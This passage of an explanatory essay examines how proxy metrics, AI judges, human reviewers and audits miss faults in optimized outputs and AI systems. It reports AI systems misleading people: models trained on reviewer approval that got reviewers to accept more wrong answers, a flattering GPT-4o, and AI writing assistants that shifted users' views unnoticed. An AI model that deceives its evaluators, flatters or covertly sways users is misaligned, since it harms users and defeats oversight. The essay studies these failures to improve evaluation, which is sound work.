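Wang and Simoncelli used this method to compare squared error with SSIM. They made 200 pairs of pictures from ten photographs at ten noise levels. The two pictures in each pair had either equal squared error or equal SSIM. Five people, including one of the researchers, chose the better picture in each pair. At low noise levels, their choices were close to chance for both kinds of pair. At medium and high levels, they agreed much more often about pairs with equal squared error than about pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better model.

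People saw differences between the pictures with equal SSIM. At high noise levels, they disagreed about which was better, and opposite preferences can average out to about 50%. A result near 50% in a preference test therefore doesn't show that two pictures look the same.

The method can prove a metric wrong by finding a difference that people notice but the metric rates as zero. It can't prove the metric right, because if people notice nothing, the search may have stopped too early. The pictures can also be so unnatural that they are weak evidence of how the metric performs in ordinary use, though this matters less if the metric is a proxy for use with an optimizer that will produce unnatural outputs anyway.

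Ma's *Group MAD Competition* extends the idea to 16 quality models. The program picks the most revealing pairs from 94,880 distorted images instead of creating new images. This keeps the distortions realistic, but it can't expose faults that appear only when someone optimizes against a metric.

An engineer can test a finished proxy with the original MAD (maximum differentiation) competition method, holding the proxy's score at the accepted limit while making another metric's score as bad as possible. The software library plenoptic can run this search, and its guide is *MAD Competition Usage*. People still have to judge whether the resulting change is noticeable, because the other metric may be wrong.

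### Can other metrics replace the panel?

A held-out metric, one that the engineer never used in optimization, can be a useful test. De Oliveira and colleagues trained enhancement models with different weights on PESQ, then computed nine measures that don't include PESQ, covering distortion, intelligibility, predicted quality and speech recognition accuracy. On both familiar and unfamiliar recordings, the version with the highest weight on PESQ came last on all nine, as it did with listeners, though some of the differences were tiny.

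The nine measures were less reliable for the version with a moderate weight. Six ranked it below the version trained without PESQ, as the listeners did, but both forms of SCOREQ ranked it first, as POLQA did. DistillMOS, a network trained on human ratings, ranked all three versions in the same order as the listeners. But when the researchers compared two versions of the other system, SEMamba, on unfamiliar recordings, DistillMOS gave a slightly higher score to the one trained with the PESQ goal, which listeners liked less. Held-out metrics can therefore detect a large failure cheaply, but they can't reliably show which of two similarly rated versions listeners will prefer.

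Combining metrics in an ensemble helps if their blind spots differ. In the earlier example with brightness and colour, a model that almost ignored colour allowed a change up to ten times the human threshold. Suppose a second model almost ignores brightness, and a change must pass both. The largest change that passes is about 1.4 times the threshold. If the engineer added only models that also ignored colour, they would give no extra protection, however many there were.

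Once the optimizer uses an ensemble, the ensemble is another proxy for human perception, so the engineer needs a different metric to check the result. That metric also becomes less independent each time the engineer uses it to choose between versions.

### Can AI judges replace people?

An AI model that can interpret pictures or sounds is much cheaper than a panel and can give reasons for its answers. In the survey of altered photographs, GPT-4o caught most of the obvious changes but missed most of the subtle ones. Today's models are far better, but recent tests suggest that vision is still one of their weaker abilities.

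*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

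*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models, solved 65.6% of them, even though a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine distinctions between things, but no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

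Neither figure is a general error rate, because Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for the models. Neither benchmark tested whether models could tell that a picture had been altered, so a current model might do better or worse at that task. Some models receive a resized copy of the picture, and resizing could remove a faint pattern.

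An AI judge can also be more sensitive than people. Gemini 4 Carbon recognized nearly all AI-written texts in Desai's study, while most readers do little better than guessing. People may miss a change that such a judge detects, so its verdict can't replace theirs, whether or not it detects a change.

Even a small error rate matters when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures have a fault that people would notice, and an AI judge correctly classifies 97% of the bad pictures and 97% of the good ones. It will flag 97 bad pictures and 297 good ones, so about three quarters of its warnings will be false. The judge is still useful, because people can check 394 pictures much faster than 10,000.

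They should also check a random sample of the pictures that the AI judge passed. If the judge misses the same faults as the proxy, those faults will be among the pictures it passed. Even if a sample of 300 contained no faulty pictures, the upper bound on the share of faulty pictures would be about 1%, or roughly 96 visibly faulty pictures among the 9,606 that passed.

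## What does it show about an AI system when its reviewers notice nothing?

Suppose 20% of an AI system's answers contain a serious error, and a reviewer reads one answer and finds nothing wrong. If reviewers notice 90% of such errors and never object to a correct answer, the chance that this answer contains an error falls from 20% to about 2%. If they notice only 10%, it falls to about 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

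The absence of objections is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if reviewers would probably have objected to a fault. For a fault to be fixed, reviewers must see the kinds of answer in which it occurs, have enough time and information to recognize it, and report it. Someone must then act on the report. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

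When reviewers notice no faults in a system, that is weaker evidence that it has none if the developer trained it on reviewers' reactions, because the training can remove the faults that reviewers notice and leave the rest. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more wrong answers after training of this kind, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

### A visible fault as a warning

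A strange result that people notice is also evidence about the proxy. The click that raised PESQ to 3.46 showed that the score no longer matched listeners' judgments of sounds of that kind. An optimizer that produces such sounds may have introduced other faults nobody has heard yet, so the developer has a reason to look for them.

Developers usually respond to complaints by repairing the proxy or filtering out the fault. One objection is that this removes the warning along with the fault. To test this, suppose a system's answers contain 100 flaws. Reviewers have a 90% chance of noticing each of 50 flaws and a 10% chance of noticing each of the other 50. A filter then removes 95% of the easily noticed flaws.

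| Kind of flaw | Flaws before | Noticed before | Flaws after | Noticed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Hard to notice | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 52.5 | 7.25 |

The repair reduces the number of noticed flaws by about 85%, but the total number of flaws by less than half. Before the repair, reviewers noticed half of the flaws. A developer who assumed they still did would conclude from seven reports that about 15 flaws remained, when there were more than 50.

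The objection is therefore right about the warning, but it doesn't show that the repair was a mistake. The system has fewer flaws than before, and none of the hidden ones are new. Whether a repair does more or less good than this depends on how it works:

| Effect of the repair | Flaws left | Noticed flaws left | Fall in noticed flaws | Fall in actual flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a shared cause, and with it 95% of both kinds | 5 | 2.5 | 95% | 95% |
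| Removes 95% of the easily noticed kind | 52.5 | 7.25 | 85% | 47.5% |
| Replaces those flaws with ones that are hard to notice | 100 | 12 | 76% | 0% |

The result in the last row could happen if the developer penalizes only the faults that people report and then continues to optimize. Complaints fall steeply in all three cases, so a developer who counts only complaints could mistake a useless repair for a good one. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a separate way to count the flaws that are hard to notice.

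### Altered pictures without the usual signs of compression

Heavy JPEG compression leaves blocks, blur or ripples, so viewers can tell that the picture has lost detail. Neural image codecs instead fill in missing detail with something plausible, so the result can look flawless and still show the wrong thing. Researchers call it a miscompression when this changes the image's meaning. In one example, the number 8 engraved on a camera lens became a 6, and in another, an arrow-shaped traffic light became a round one.

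In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) studied how people interpret these changes. In a laboratory, 115 computer science students each compared 12 pictures with their originals, without a time limit. Six pictures were miscompressions, three were ordinary JPEGs, two came from neural codecs but kept their meaning, and one was identical to the original. The instructions stated that the two pictures in each pair differed. Students who saw a difference then rated three statements about it on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly".

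The table shows the difference, in steps on the rating scale, between each kind of picture's average rating and the average for all the others, after adjusting for differences among people and among scenes.

| Statement about the difference | Miscompressions | Ordinary JPEGs |
|---|---|---|
| It could cause a misunderstanding | +0.98 | −1.03 |
| Someone edited the picture on purpose | +0.99 | −1.11 |
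| It is an uncontrolled distortion | −0.71 | +0.79 |

The students recognized JPEG damage as damage, but they tended to mistake miscompressions for deliberate edits. If the sender and the recipient compared their copies, one might wrongly accuse the other of tampering.

The students in this experiment had the original and knew to look for a difference, so the results don't show how often people miss a miscompression without that help. Most of the students saw that something had changed, but 36% saw no difference when open window shades appeared closed, and 15% saw none in a photograph of Paris from which people had vanished. Someone who receives only the compressed picture has much less to go on. If the lens shows a clear 6, they can't tell from the picture that it used to be an 8.

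It also doesn't show how common the problem is, since Hofer and Böhme chose the examples by hand and describe miscompressions as rare. Still, their dataset, *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (2025), contains about 18,000 that people found and labelled. In *Implications of Neural Compression to Scientific Images*, Cardenuto, Krinsky and colleagues found that subtle changes from neural codecs did not significantly reduce performance at answering questions about scientific images or detecting copied regions in them. But software did both tasks, and its average score could stay the same even if a few images had a wrong digit.

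Hofer and Böhme suggest that platforms let users report miscompressions and use the reports to improve future codecs. Users can report only what they notice, so the reports would work like the filter in the example. Hofer and Böhme also suggest a button that shows the picture as the sender saw it. This would help even when the received copy looks perfect, if people use it when something important depends on a detail.

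### Faint changes that sway a choice

A change might also influence people without their noticing it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with photographs altered to make ten image classifiers mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. For cats and dogs, and for two vegetables, they also made clearly more mistakes than on pictures with the same alteration added upside down, so the extra noise alone doesn't explain the effect.

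But the researchers deliberately made these changes large enough to see, altering pixel values by up to 32 out of 255. People with unlimited time generally named the right animal.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and set no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, and chose which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make classifiers label it a cat, and the other to make them label it something else. At 2 levels, people chose the "cat" version about 52% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The output of a classifier that the researchers had not used to make the changes matched the alteration 85% of the time.

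The effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. People in the bird survey described earlier did poorly at spotting changes of 2 levels, so this effect is better evidence that changes people don't notice can influence them. It still isn't proof, because Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask the same people whether they could see the alteration. The participants also had almost nothing else to base their choice on. Someone choosing a product or a candidate has other reasons for their choice, which would probably outweigh an effect of two percentage points. The researchers did not test any practical consequences.

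Larger effects come from text that people can read easily but don't recognize as biased. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public controversies, with an AI assistant suggesting text that favoured one side. Afterwards, the participants' stated views had moved towards that side, though most were unaware of the bias or its influence. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that views shifted even among people who used none of the suggestions, and that warnings did not help. These experiments show that a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that an assistant is unbiased, but not that ordinary assistants are biased, since the researchers built in the bias on purpose.

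### More reviewers and better ones

One remedy is to use more reviewers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online used web searches to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

That gain is smaller than it could have been because people tended to get the same sentences wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority of five such people would have been right about 90% of the time. Practice helped more than voting did. In a later round, when people in the same pool had more experience, individuals were right 82.7% of the time on average.

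Several experts can also miss the same errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. If none of them looked up the references, another reviewer with the same habits would probably have missed the invented ones too.

### Review with help from AI

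AI reviewers can check far more than people can, and their mistakes only partly overlap with people's. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, well above the majority judgment of human reviewers. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

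People who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence followed it too often when it was wrong. Showing them only the evidence avoided this. Once people had more practice, however, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate than working alone. A company that measured the benefit once and assumed it would last could end up with worse reviews.

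Researchers can also plant errors in a paper to measure what an AI reviewer misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which give a reviewer, human or AI, nothing odd to react to. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

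Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant. The AI systems generally caught a larger share of the more severe errors, and three of the strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers just asked for a referee report, and 61% when they gave it detailed instructions. It is therefore hard to interpret a clean report from an AI reviewer without knowing exactly what the reviewer was told to check.

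The models in both studies date from June 2026 or earlier, so newer ones would probably find more. Litvak did not count false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

Planted errors can also show how reliably human reviewers' silence indicates that a flaw is absent. In the filtering example, a developer who planted 50 flaws of each kind would find that reviewers noticed about 45 of one and 5 of the other, and would know not to rely on complaints to reveal the second kind. But the developer has to think of that kind of flaw before planting it, and planted errors may not resemble the ones the system makes by itself.

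### Checks that do not depend on noticing

Some faults look normal but are easy to find with a routine check. An invented citation can have a plausible title, real researchers' names and a suitable journal, but it won't appear in a database. The company GPTZero found the 100 invented citations at NeurIPS by using software to look up the references in 4,841 papers, and people then confirmed the suspicious cases.

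The problem seems to be growing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which covers language research, suggests that peer review filters out some papers with suspected invented references, but that reviewers' effort alone is becoming less adequate.

Making such checks compulsory helps. Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have retrieved the same papers but never did. In machine learning, compulsory retrieval gave no advantage, probably because the models already knew that literature. Running code also raised one model's detection of numerical errors in astrophysics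 from 79% to 91%, with the same instructions.

These checks work only where there is something definite to check against, so they can't establish whether advice is wise or a compliment is deserved. Even where they apply, they can miss problems. A database can show that a source exists, but not that an answer represents it fairly, and a program may pass a test that leaves out the case that matters.

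Audits of random samples cover a wider range of faults than complaints do, because complaints come mostly from answers in which something looked wrong, while a random sample also includes answers that looked fine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers each contained one of the flaws in the filtering example, and auditors thoroughly checked 200 answers before the repair and 200 after it. They would expect to find about 20 flaws before and 10 or 11 after, which correctly suggests that the repair removed about half. The estimate would be rough, because the second figure could easily fall anywhere from 5 to 17 by chance.

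In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) audited 2,500 randomly chosen AI papers that had passed peer review. Their checker, built on GPT-5, flagged at least one objective mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Most were minor, such as a wrong symbol in a formula, and peer reviewers may have seen some and not thought them worth mentioning. But the researchers judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes could affect a paper's results or mislead readers.

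An audit can miss mistakes too. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes, their checker found 60% of them. If that rate and the share of flagged mistakes that were confirmed held for all the papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is rough because the planted mistakes were in only five papers, and the confirmed ones came from papers the checker had rated as having more serious problems. Auditors of an AI assistant likewise need more time and better sources than ordinary reviewers, or they will miss the same hidden faults.

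### Human judgments kept out of training

Another proposal is to collect some human judgments and never train on them. If a system's score from the reward model keeps rising while these held-out judgments get worse, the developer knows the reward model has gone wrong. Jain and colleagues expect that human judgments may still be needed for evaluation even if AI raters provide the judgments used for training.

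No published experiment seems to directly test how well held-out human ratings protect against this problem. The argument for them is still strong, because a system can't learn to satisfy judgments that nobody uses to train it or to choose between versions. Litvak makes a related point about planted errors, writing that publishing the benchmark ends its usefulness. Anyone repeating the test should prepare new papers.

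Choosing between versions by their held-out ratings can inflate the chosen version's score, even if no version was trained on those ratings. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an assistant, all of which would satisfy people 80% of the time, and gets 200 held-out ratings for each. By chance alone, the best version will typically score about 85%. A developer who reports that figure will be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist, so the chosen version needs a new set of ratings.

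Held-out ratings also can't reveal a weakness that all the raters share. The people who judged the answers in Wen's experiment had not supplied the training data, and the trained models still misled them. New raters with three minutes and no specialist knowledge would probably make the same mistakes. It is therefore most useful to hold out slower judgments from people who can check an answer against its sources. These judgments are expensive, so a developer will have few of them and more reason to keep them out of training.
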